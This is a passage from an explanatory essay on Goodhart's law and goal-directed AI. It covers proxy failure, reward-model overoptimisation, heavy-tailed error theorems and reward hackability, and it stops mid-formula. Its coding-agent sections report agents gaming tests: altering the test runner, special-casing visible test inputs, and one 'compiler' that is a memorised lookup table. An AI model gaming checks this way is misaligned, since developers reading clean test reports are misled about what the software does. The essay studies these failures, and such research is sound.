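# Goodhart's law and consequentialist agents: whether proxy failure and goal pursuit are defaults in capable AI

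## Proxies, optimisation pressure and the two claims

Goodhart's law is the observation, first made about monetary policy, that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. In AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their designers want, people use the law to argue that any measure training pushes up will eventually stop tracking what it stood for. A second claim, often made alongside the first, is that an AI system able to do very hard things will tend to choose actions for their predicted results, as a person with a plan does, even if its builders never meant to make something that pursues goals. People who expect alignment to be hard often believe both claims and treat them as one, although they need different evidence.

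### A coding agent and its tests

A coding agent is a language model that can read a codebase, edit files and run programs without a person at each step. Its developers want working software, but they can't feed that goal directly into a training process, so they write tests and reward the agent when its code passes them. The target is what the developers want, whether or not anyone can write it down. The share of tests passed is the proxy, which is the measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the target.

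Code that a programmer writes in good faith usually works if it passes its tests, which is why people use tests to judge code. But an agent can make tests pass in other ways. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, describes agents that alter the program running the tests, or write code specialised to the sample inputs and expected strings of the tests they can see. Researchers call it reward hacking when a trained system scores highly by a route its designers did not want.

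Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far proxy and target diverge in this situation. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests that check features one at a time. The researchers withheld a second set, which tests the same features in combination and adds no new requirements. For a database task, for example, the visible tests check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test checks both in one query. The researchers measured reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates.

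Every model tested could pass essentially all the visible tests. Results on the hidden tests varied, and the largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. One agent's compiler was actually a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs.

That last case is plainly cheating, but many of the others may not be. This measure gives the same score to an agent that games the tests and one that tries honestly but can't get its features to work together. Weaker models also had larger gaps, which incompetence would produce too. The cause matters less to a developer reading a clean test report, because the report overstates what the software can do either way. The broader term for this is a Goodhart failure, in which optimising the proxy improves the target less than the proxy score suggests, or makes it worse.

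### What training rewards and what the model learns

Developers shape a model like this in two main ways. Imitative learning trains it to predict what people write, here existing code, so that it produces similar output. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model make attempts, scores them, and adjusts the model so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Imitation usually comes first. For example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) started with GPT-3 models that had already learned from human-written demonstrations, then optimised them for reward.

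Tests cover only some of what developers care about. Nobody has a test for whether code is pleasant to maintain or an explanation is helpful, so developers build a reward model, a second network that learns from human judgements and then scores outputs during training. In the setting that Gao and colleagues studied, the reward model learns to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Its score can be wrong in two ways, because the network can mispredict the person's judgement and the person can misjudge the response.

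Test scores and reward-model scores are both training objectives, the quantities that training uses to adjust the model. The trained model's goal, if it has one, may differ from the training objective. Reward affects the model only by changing its parameters, and those changes need not make it want reward. A coding agent with a perfect test record might have learned to aim at working software or at passing tests, or it might have no goal, only many habits that happen to produce passing code. If the training tasks reward all three equally, we can't tell from the record which one training produced.

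AI training is often compared to evolution. In online conversations from September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagree about how hard alignment is, discussed whether training an AI on examples of obedience would give it obedience as a goal. Yudkowsky noted that natural selection optimised humans for genetic fitness but did not produce people who set out to maximise it. He argued that optimising hard for one thing produces "contextual correlates" of it, meaning things that went along with it in the circumstances where the optimising happened. Ngo answered that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so it is unsurprising that selection failed to make it their goal. A language model is different because it may understand quite well what its trainers want, but this doesn't settle whether training would make the model adopt that as its goal.

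So two things can go wrong with the coding agent. The tests can fail to measure whether the software works, and the agent can learn to pursue something other than passing the tests. Goodhart's law in its usual form concerns the first problem.

### Measuring optimisation pressure

To check a claim about what happens when a proxy is "optimised hard enough", we need to define optimisation pressure. It is how strongly a process selects for high proxy scores, and we can measure it by how far behaviour moves from what it would be without selection.

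The clearest example, best-of-n selection, involves no training. The developers draw n programs from the same model, score each one on the proxy, and keep the highest scorer. There is no selection when n = 1, but when n = 100 the developers see only the best scorer out of a hundred, and programs selected this way differ as a group from what the model ordinarily writes.

The standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Take an output and ask how many times more likely selection has made it. Take the logarithm of that ratio, then average over the outputs that the selected process actually delivers. The result is zero if selection changed nothing, and it grows as the process concentrates on outputs that used to be rare. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n selection the usual formula is

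KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives about 3.6 nats for n = 100.

All possible outputs can be ranked by proxy score on a scale u from 0 to 1, so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on it. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n draws, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

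This kind of pressure grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of draws, so each further increase takes many more draws. A thousand draws give about 5.9 nats. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 draws, which give about 10 nats.

The formula's derivation assumes a smooth ranking, with no ties or repeated outputs, which bears directly on the coding example. Earlier work, including that of Gao and colleagues, used the formula as an exact value. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The bound is close to the true divergence when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice among the n draws, but it can also be far too high. For a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, however many draws one takes.

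A scorer that returns only "pass" or "fail" has much the same effect on a model that writes endlessly varied programs. If half of the programs pass, further draws can't improve the score once the sample contains one passing program, so a hundred draws apply about 0.7 nats of pressure rather than the 3.6 the formula gives. If only one program in a thousand passes, the pressure can reach at most log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. A crude test therefore limits how much pressure selection can put on it, while a reward model that grades every output to several decimal places has no such low limit.

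KL divergence also has limits as a general measure of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that RL moves much further from the starting model than best-of-n selection does for a comparable gain, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the divergence without changing the proxy or the target, while a tiny change in the right place can have a large effect. The measure works well enough within one method, but there is no agreed unit for comparing the amount of optimisation across methods.

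### From monetary targets to reward models

Goodhart's law comes from a remark that Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, made at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. He said that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". A 1990 bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia lists his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to the law.

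Goodhart's law came out of a policy failure. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog, describes how central banks in the early 1970s looked for a measure of the money supply that had moved steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. They then tried to control inflation by controlling that measure. By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property crash would explain some of this, but in most countries the breakdown was especially bad for the measure the authorities had chosen. The account calls the law a humorous throwaway line with only limited observation behind it. The blog doesn't say where the account came from, but there is some evidence that it is Goodhart's, because he used the same phrase in an interview. According to Radix UK's *Big data*, he said he was better known for "a throwaway line in a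 speech" than for his academic articles.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's. Campbell's law says that social indicators become prone to corruption once decisions depend on them.

The best-known version came two decades later, in *'Improving ratings'*, an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) about the spread of auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." On a web page collecting statements of the law, McIntyre (2000) credits her with making it more general and notes that she was following an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin. Her "target" is the number people aim at, which is the proxy in the terms used for the coding agent. Her wording is easier to remember than Goodhart's and makes a stronger claim, because it applies to any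 measure and drops his qualification that regularities "tend to" collapse under control.

AI researchers adopted the general version. Gao and colleagues open their paper with Strathern's sentence and apply it to reward models. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four ways this happens. They argue that the effect matters particularly for AI because its importance depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, and AI offers more of that power than a ministry or a university does. This reasoning supports a worry that grows with optimisation pressure. Neither Goodhart's observation nor Strathern's aphorism establishes the stronger claim that every proxy must fail.

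### From a disagreement about agency to "pervasive consequentialism"

The second idea has a shorter history, most of it online. In the 2021 conversations, Ngo suggested that people might build AI systems that are much better than humans at understanding the world but much less inclined to pursue goals in it. He thought this was most likely in mathematics. Yudkowsky replied that people who expect this underestimate how much the two abilities have in common. On his account, a mind is effective at hard problems because it searches for actions whose results score well, and humans succeed only to the extent that their thinking approximates such a search. He called this pattern "consequentialism", meaning a way of choosing actions rather than the ethical theory of the same name. He allowed that a superhuman theorem-prover without much agency might be possible.

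He also said that he had repeatedly failed to get the point across and didn't know what exercises would teach people to see it. Raymond Arnold (2022) tried to explain it for him in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation between Arnold and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The post attributes the difficulty to the hard task itself, whatever kind of system takes it on. Ngo objected in the comments that the same reasoning would apply to winning at chess, where it clearly fails. The argument therefore depends heavily on which tasks count as hard.

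### The two claims

The first claim is that, for any target and any measurable proxy that falls short of it, enough optimisation pressure on the proxy will produce a Goodhart failure. The second claim is that an AI system capable of sufficiently hard tasks will tend to choose actions because it predicts they will lead to outcomes it prefers, even when nobody set out to build an agent.

Neither claim implies the other. If the first is true and the second false, developers could draw ten thousand programs from a model with no goals, keep the one that scores best on the tests, and end up with a lookup table of test answers. Selection alone would have produced it, without anything in the system planning to cheat. If the second is true and the first false, the coding agent would be a planner that chooses each edit for its predicted effect, but at least some proxies would hold up under any amount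 of pressure. A planner aimed at one of those proxies would keep delivering what the developers wanted.

The two claims also need separate evidence. The memorising "compiler" that Zhao and colleagues found shows a proxy failing, but it doesn't show whether the agent that wrote it was pursuing a goal.

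## Four ways a proxy and its target come apart

A lookup table of memorised test answers is a severe Goodhart failure, and many others do less damage. Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart failures by what breaks the link between proxy and target. In the regressional variant, the score contains some error, so selecting for high scores also selects for error. In the extremal variant, selection reaches unusual cases where the relationship between score and target no longer holds. In the causal variant, someone acts to raise the score, and the action changes how the score relates to the target. In the adversarial variant, another party with different goals exploits the proxy. Several of these often happen together.

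### Telling the variants apart

Some robots run on a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers can apply best-of-n selection to the movements it proposes, with a separate network as the scorer. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, as the number of proposals grows, the scorer is increasingly likely to have overrated the winner. Regressional error has this effect even when the scorer is right on average, because the winner's high score is probably partly luck. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) connects this to the "optimizer's curse", which Smith and Winkler described in 2006. To check for regressional error, the developers can rescore the winners with a second scorer whose errors are unrelated to the first's. If the failure is purely regressional,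 the new scores will be lower by an amount that the developers could have predicted from unselected movements.

That prediction fails in the extremal variant. A reward model's scores may be meaningless on text unlike the ordinary text it learned from. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attack called TOMPA, which searches for any sequence of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that a reward model scores highly. The search can produce nonsense with an abnormally high reward. The fault lies in how the reward model scores strange text, and it would misjudge the same nonsense if a model had produced it by accident. A contrived attack therefore still demonstrates the extremal variant if the score is misleading on that kind of output.

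The causal variant arises only when someone intervenes, so the test for it is whether a proxy that works in observed data fails when someone acts on it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) simulates a similar problem in a recommender system. The simulated user's tastes drift towards whatever the system has already shown them, and the proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. But the setting with the highest proxy score, about 61,100, gave an actual satisfaction of 986, while the best setting would have given about 56,500. A recommender like this can perform well on records of past behaviour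 and fail once live users respond to it.

Recommenders are also an example of the adversarial variant. Platforms often rank posts by engagement, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that such systems easily amplify misinformation such as false medical cures. People who want to spread it can write posts to suit the ranking. A failure is adversarial if it depends on what the other party knows about the proxy. If the platform secretly changed its ranking rule, these posts would lose their advantage until their writers worked out the new rule. Random error and a reward model's blind spot don't adapt in this way.

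The same act can belong to different variants depending on who does it. Manheim and Garrabrant count a teacher changing students' grades as causal if the teacher is using the grades to pursue a goal, and as adversarial if somebody else is. By the same reasoning, when a coding agent alters the program that runs its tests, the failure is causal if the agent is just part of the developers' optimisation process and adversarial if the agent has goals of its own.

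### Normal errors

The regressional variant is easy to calculate. Suppose the proxy score is the target plus an independent error, so knowing the target's value doesn't help predict the error. Suppose also that the target and the error each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score then follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41.

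The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 candidates has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Target and error have the same distribution, so each accounts for half the expected score, and the winner's expected target value is about 1.8. For the best of 10,000, the expected score is about 5.4 and the expected target value about 2.7.

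Anyone who treats the score as the winner's true value will overrate the winner. More selection makes this mistake larger, but it also makes the winner better. Developers who could select on the target itself would get 2.5 from 100 candidates and 3.9 from 10,000, so the errors in the score reduce the possible gain by a bit under a third. If developers know how large the errors tend to be, they can correct the estimate by halving every score, though this doesn't change which candidate comes first.

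El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that, with normal errors, the correlation between score and target among the top scorers falls very slowly towards zero. The top scorers have nearly the same score but their target values still vary, so the score is a poor guide to which of them is best. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case because the target keeps rising anyway.

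They also allow the error to depend on the target, as long as the two are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of the target, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. If the target varies more than the error does, its expected value among candidates scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m

When a = b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is one half, as in the calculation above. The target can fall as m rises only if a + c, the covariance between target and proxy, is negative. In that case, the proxy was negatively correlated with the target before any selection. So if light selection on a jointly normal proxy raises the target, heavier selection raises it further.

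### Heavy-tailed errors

That reassuring result depends on how quickly extreme values become rare in a normal distribution. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) notes that fewer than 1% of the normal draws that exceed four standard deviations also exceed five. An extreme value of either the target or the error is therefore very improbable, so a high total most likely comes from a fair amount of each. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. If the error is heavy-tailed and the target isn't, an enormous total most likely comes from one enormous error and an ordinary target value.

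For example, suppose a program is either good, with a target value of +1, or bad, with a value of −1, and the two are equally common. If a program scores s, its error is s − 1 if it is good and s + 1 if it is bad. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is good are the error's probability density at s − 1 divided by its density at s + 1. The table gives the resulting chance that the program is good for three error distributions. The Laplace distribution (here with scale 1) decays exponentially on each side. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed, and its density eventually falls as the inverse fourth power of distance from the center.

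| Error | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 98% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Student's t | 90% | 88% | 69% | 52% |

If errors follow the t distribution, a program that scores 100 is expected to be barely better than one picked at random, because an error of 101 is almost as likely as an error of 99. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for independent errors and targets that have a maximum. As best-of-n selection gets stronger, the expected target value approaches its maximum with normal errors, levels off at a plateau with Laplace errors, and returns to the average with heavy-tailed errors.

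Thomas and Kwa covered targets with no maximum. They assume that the error is independent of the target, that it is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than usual, and that the target's tail is thinner by more than a linear factor. Under these assumptions, the expected target among candidates above a score threshold falls back to the unselected average as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is thinner than an exponential, the expected target instead rises without limit. A heavy tail in the target is not a problem, since high scores then come mostly from real quality.

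"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result. If the error is independent of the target value, selecting for high scores can't bring the expected target value below average, because a candidate with a higher target value needs a smaller upward error to reach any given score. The developers lose everything they had gained from moderate selection, as well as the effort they spent on the search, but on average they do no worse than if they had picked at random.

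El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough guide to when the decline begins, based on the correlation between proxy and target. It assumes that the target has a maximum and that the error follows a power law (a common type of heavy tail). At a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. But in another of their examples, where the target also follows a power law, the damage appears only around the top one in four million.

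Tests on small samples can therefore miss the problem. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, a t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom still gave better results at n = 512, even though in theory its gains must eventually disappear. A defect confined to the top thousandth of scores has almost no effect until n is in the hundreds, so developers who see quality rise up to n = 100 have learned little about what happens at n = 10,000.

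### Heavy tails and KL penalties

Developers who train a model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model. They hope that keeping the model close to where it began will limit how much it can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail. If the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any average reward, however high, and any KL divergence, however small, some model reaches that reward within that divergence.

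As a made-up example, suppose the starting model's chance of getting a reward above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, and scaling down the other probabilities slightly to compensate, increases the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 instead also increases the average by about 15, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. Getting the same increase from even higher rewards can make the KL penalty as small as one likes.

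A model like this behaves almost exactly as the starting model did, apart from very rare outputs with absurd rewards. Kwa and colleagues show that if the target is light-tailed, a divergence this small hardly changes its average, even though the reward can grow without limit. This holds even if the error and the target are not independent. Their positive result assumes that the error and the target are independent, that both are light-tailed, and that the target has no maximum. Under those assumptions, relaxing the penalty raises the expected target without limit.

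The negative theorem proves only that such models exist. Whether training would find one depends on the training process, as the researchers acknowledge. A real language model can write only finitely many texts of a given length, so its rewards have a maximum and can be heavy-tailed only up to that maximum.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real rewards behave this way, using two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal, except that Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one they found scored about 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for the chat model's texts, and the chat model was extremely unlikely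 to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would take about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, which is much less reward per nat than in the made-up example. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed error but doesn't prove it.

Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they made heavy tails artificially by raising the size of each reward to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. This exaggerates the extremes but leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, so best-of-n selection would choose the same outputs. It did change the results of training with a KL penalty. With the exaggerated rewards, the trained model's quality rose and then collapsed as it moved away from the starting model. They measured quality with a second, stronger reward model,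 so the collapse is, strictly speaking, in another proxy.

The collapse went away when they replaced the KL penalty with one that uses Rényi divergence, which rises much more than KL divergence when a few outputs become vastly more likely. In the made-up example, the model that gets rewards above 1,000 one time in a hundred has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but an order-2 Rényi divergence of about 11.5 nats. The Rényi divergence is larger still for more extreme rewards, so the model can no longer reach them with only a small penalty. But the theorem that Zhang and colleagues prove for this penalty limits only how far the reward can rise, which doesn't guarantee anything about the target.

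### Errors that depend on the target

If real reward models have light-tailed errors, as these measurements suggest, and those errors are independent of the target, more optimisation should keep improving results. Gao and colleagues found that it eventually made results worse. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors aren't independent.

They give an example in which light-tailed errors fail for this reason. The target is standard normal. Outputs with a target value between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and all other outputs are scored exactly. The errors average zero at every level of quality. But an excellent output gets only the score it deserves, while a mediocre one sometimes scores far higher by chance, and at extreme scores the mediocre outputs greatly outnumber the excellent ones. The expected target value returns to the average of 0, as it did with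 heavy tails.

Selecting on a proxy can also push quality below average. Gui and colleagues proved that, when errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on quality, best-of-n selection with unlimited n settles on the quality level where the errors have the largest spread. If the worst outputs are the hardest to score, selection settles on those. Their simulations support this. In one case, selection reduced quality even though the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

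*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates where the trouble starts for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose that right answers have normal scores with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and wrong answers have a lower mean μ₂ but a larger standard deviation σ₂. The best wrong answer's score catches up with that of the best right answer at roughly

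n = exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)]

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, that happens at about 3,000 draws. If the larger standard deviation is 1.5, it happens at about seven. So a fairly small change in how unevenly the scorer errs can determine whether best-of-100 is safe.

When errors are heavy-tailed and depend on the target, selecting for high scores can lower the expected target without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed such a case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target, but its tail gets heavier as the target gets worse. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the target can't go below zero and large errors tend to accompany low target values, so selection drives the expected target towards zero. The expected target falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, so the rule that heavier-tailed errors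 do more damage no longer holds once errors depend on the target. If the error's density falls as the third power of its size, raising the score threshold tenfold divides the expected target by about 100, and if it falls as the fifth power, by about 10,000.

These are all constructed cases, but Gui and colleagues also looked for the problem in existing data. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, for 65 combinations, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 combinations, the answers in the top eighth by score were better than average. In the other six, all on the same programming benchmark, they were worse. For one of those six reward models, a 7B Starling model, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a program chosen at random.

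Starling is also one of the two reward models whose scores had looked light-tailed. The two results come from different texts, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the shape of the scores is a poor guide to safety. Gui and colleagues tested this and found that the spread of the top scores predicted failures no better than chance. To predict failures well, they needed to know which answers were correct. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) is more optimistic. Its method estimates the tail for each prompt from the scores alone and selects more cautiously where the tail is heavy. The paper reports better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests. However, it calls a tail heavy when many answers score near the top of a bounded scale, which is a different property from the one in the theorems.

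### Wasted effort and lost value

In the regressional variant with independent error, developers waste effort but don't end up below average. They get some of the improvement they hoped for or, with heavy tails, possibly none. Softer selection, which makes high scorers more likely, but not certain, to be selected, can recover some of the loss. It helped modestly in the robot experiments.

The extremal variant has no comparable limit, because the target can take any value in a region where nobody has checked it. This is the main objection to assuming independence in a review published with Thomas and Kwa's post. The reviewer writes that smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more imitation humans than real ones. Such an error depends on which region the optimiser has reached, unlike random noise around the target, and the target's value there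 may be far worse than average.

Causal failures vary more in how much damage they do. If someone changes only the recorded score, the target stays as it was and the measure becomes useless. An intervention that also changes the target, as when a recommender reshapes its users' tastes, can do real damage. The damage from adversarial failures depends on what the other party wants and how much it can do. In the possibly apocryphal story that Manheim and Garrabrant retell, the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before.

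The reassuring results therefore cover only one of the four variants, and only when the error is independent of the target. Kwa and colleagues say this independence doesn't seem to hold in practice. The six failures on the programming benchmark support their claim, because independent error would not have made the selected programs worse on average than random ones.

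## The argument that every proxy fails under enough pressure

In the statistical models, whether a proxy survives heavy optimisation depends on the distribution of its errors, which developers rarely know. People who think every proxy must eventually fail usually start from something more basic, the difficulty of saying what we want. Their argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can fully specify the target.
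2. The proxy and the target therefore rank some of the available options differently.
3. Strong optimisation finds those options.
4. The resulting loss is large.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems in the field, made the more cautious claim that reward hacking "may be a deep and general problem". It predicted that reward hacking would become more common as AI systems and their environments grew more complex. The stronger claim that every proxy fails requires all four premises to hold for every target and every imperfect proxy for it.

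### Specifying the target

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing a reward function to drafting a contract. Both require putting intentions into a form that can guide another party's behaviour, and some of what was intended gets left out. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, add that human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many unusual cases undecided. According to Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, concepts like "happiness" and "being alive" rest on abstractions that are hard to ground in physics, so any formal version will be imperfect.

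The premise that the target is not fully specified is probably the safest of the four. One objection is that nobody has to write the target down, because a reward model can learn it, much as a new employee works out what an employer wants without a complete list of rules. Maier and colleagues answer that a reward model learns from limited data and makes mistakes of its own, which seems right. But the premise establishes little, because "not fully specified" covers both a reward that ignores human life and one that is slightly wrong about how to name variables.

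Maier and colleagues also point out that people's choices are often inconsistent, so there may be no single ranking of outcomes that captures what a person wants. This makes the target harder to specify, but it is also a problem for the rest of the argument. It means that for some pairs of options there is no fact about which one the person prefers, so a proxy can't get those pairs wrong.

### Options in the wrong order

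An incomplete proxy can still rank every option acceptably. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose its owner values the three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. This reward never favours a result the owner considers worse. If the owner rewards only the attic, the ranking goes wrong, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms.

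A policy is a rule for what a system does in each situation, and a stochastic policy may choose at random with set probabilities. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions, a proxy and a target, hackable if there are two policies where one has the higher expected score on the proxy and the other has the higher expected score on the target. They prove that, over all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. Apart from these uninteresting cases, every proxy ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the target.

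Rewarding the cleaning robot only for the attic and the bedroom was safe when it either cleaned a room or didn't, but it is no longer safe once the robot can act randomly. A policy that cleans the attic half the time, and nothing else, earns an average reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen earns nothing but is worth 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

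This happens in general because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less if the problem discounts the future. We multiply each of these frequencies by the reward for that action in that state, then add the results. We can therefore picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and each reward function as a steady slope across the space of points. If two slopes point in different directions, some small step goes up one and down the other. The system can take that step because stochastic policies fill the space between the deterministic ones.

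Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose reward is close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic policies, because each of these sets still allows small policy changes in every direction.

The theorem proves that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. A cleaning robot that starts by doing nothing and gradually earns more reward will probably end up cleaning the attic and the bedroom every time. The owner gets two clean rooms out of three and loses nothing during training. The wrong ranking matters only if the robot starts out reliably cleaning the kitchen and training makes it occasionally clean the attic instead.

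The definition also ignores the size and direction of a reversal. A reward for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent is very unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

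Skalse and colleagues proved that the result changes when there are only finitely many policies, because every target then has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the target. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this, requiring that the policies, pictured as points, not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that isn't constant must either agree with the target about which is better or reverse it. The paper also proves a similar impossibility result for AI systems that plan using an imperfect model of the world, but finds no matching exception for finite sets.

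A neural network on a computer has finitely many possible settings, so strictly speaking it can follow only finitely many policies. This offers limited reassurance, because the proof finds the safe proxy by gradually changing the target until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse, and doing this deliberately would require already knowing the target very well.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes a more practical approach and compares only the policies that matter, which are a reference policy and the policy that scores best on the current proxy. Under its assumptions, the proxy and the target are not hackable on that pair. The proxy may still rank thousands of other policies incorrectly, but developers don't need it to rank them all if they only want to know whether optimisation has improved on the reference.

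### Whether optimisation finds the bad options

There is good reason to expect strong optimisation to find a proxy's mistakes. A learned reward function scores outputs that vary along many dimensions, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that it may be open to hacking if its values are pathologically high along even one of them. A search for high scores will tend to find those outputs. However, a proxy can misjudge many options and still correctly identify the best one.

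Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often optimising a proxy ends up hurting the target in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. In each environment they drew two reward functions at random, used the first as the target, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies of varying quality. They then optimised the proxies with increasing pressure, so that the agent acted less and less randomly. The target reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points.

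They describe this as "common (albeit not universal)", but they counted any fall in the target, however small. The rewards were also random, unlike those that people design deliberately, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail. It does show that an agent can fully optimise an imperfect proxy without making the target fall.

Their geometric account explains both outcomes. As before, we picture each policy as a point and each reward function as a slope. The possible policies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces and corners, like a cut gem, and for any reward function, at least one corner is among the best points.

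Suppose the proxy rises fastest to the east and the target rises fastest in a direction 60 degrees north of east. An optimiser that starts inside the shape and heads east improves both, though the target gains only half as much as the proxy. It then reaches a wall that runs south-east. To keep raising the proxy, it slides along the wall, in a direction 45 degrees from the proxy's and 105 degrees from the target's. Each unit of movement now raises the proxy by 0.71 and lowers the target by 0.26. Neither reward function has changed, but no policy change available at the wall improves both.

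The corners explain why many proxies never fail. If we turn the direction of the proxy slightly, the same corner usually remains the best. Past some critical angle, the best policy jumps to a different corner. A proxy whose error stays below that angle leads a perfect optimiser to the policy that is best for the target. By the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, the proxy still misranks some policies, but a perfect optimiser doesn't end up with any of them. Such a proxy is a counterexample to the claim that every imperfect proxy fails under enough pressure.

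Karwowski and colleagues use the same picture to work out when to stop. Suppose developers don't know the target but do know that its direction is within some angle θ of the proxy's. A step at an angle φ from the proxy is then at most φ + θ from the target, so it is certain to help as long as

φ + θ < 90°

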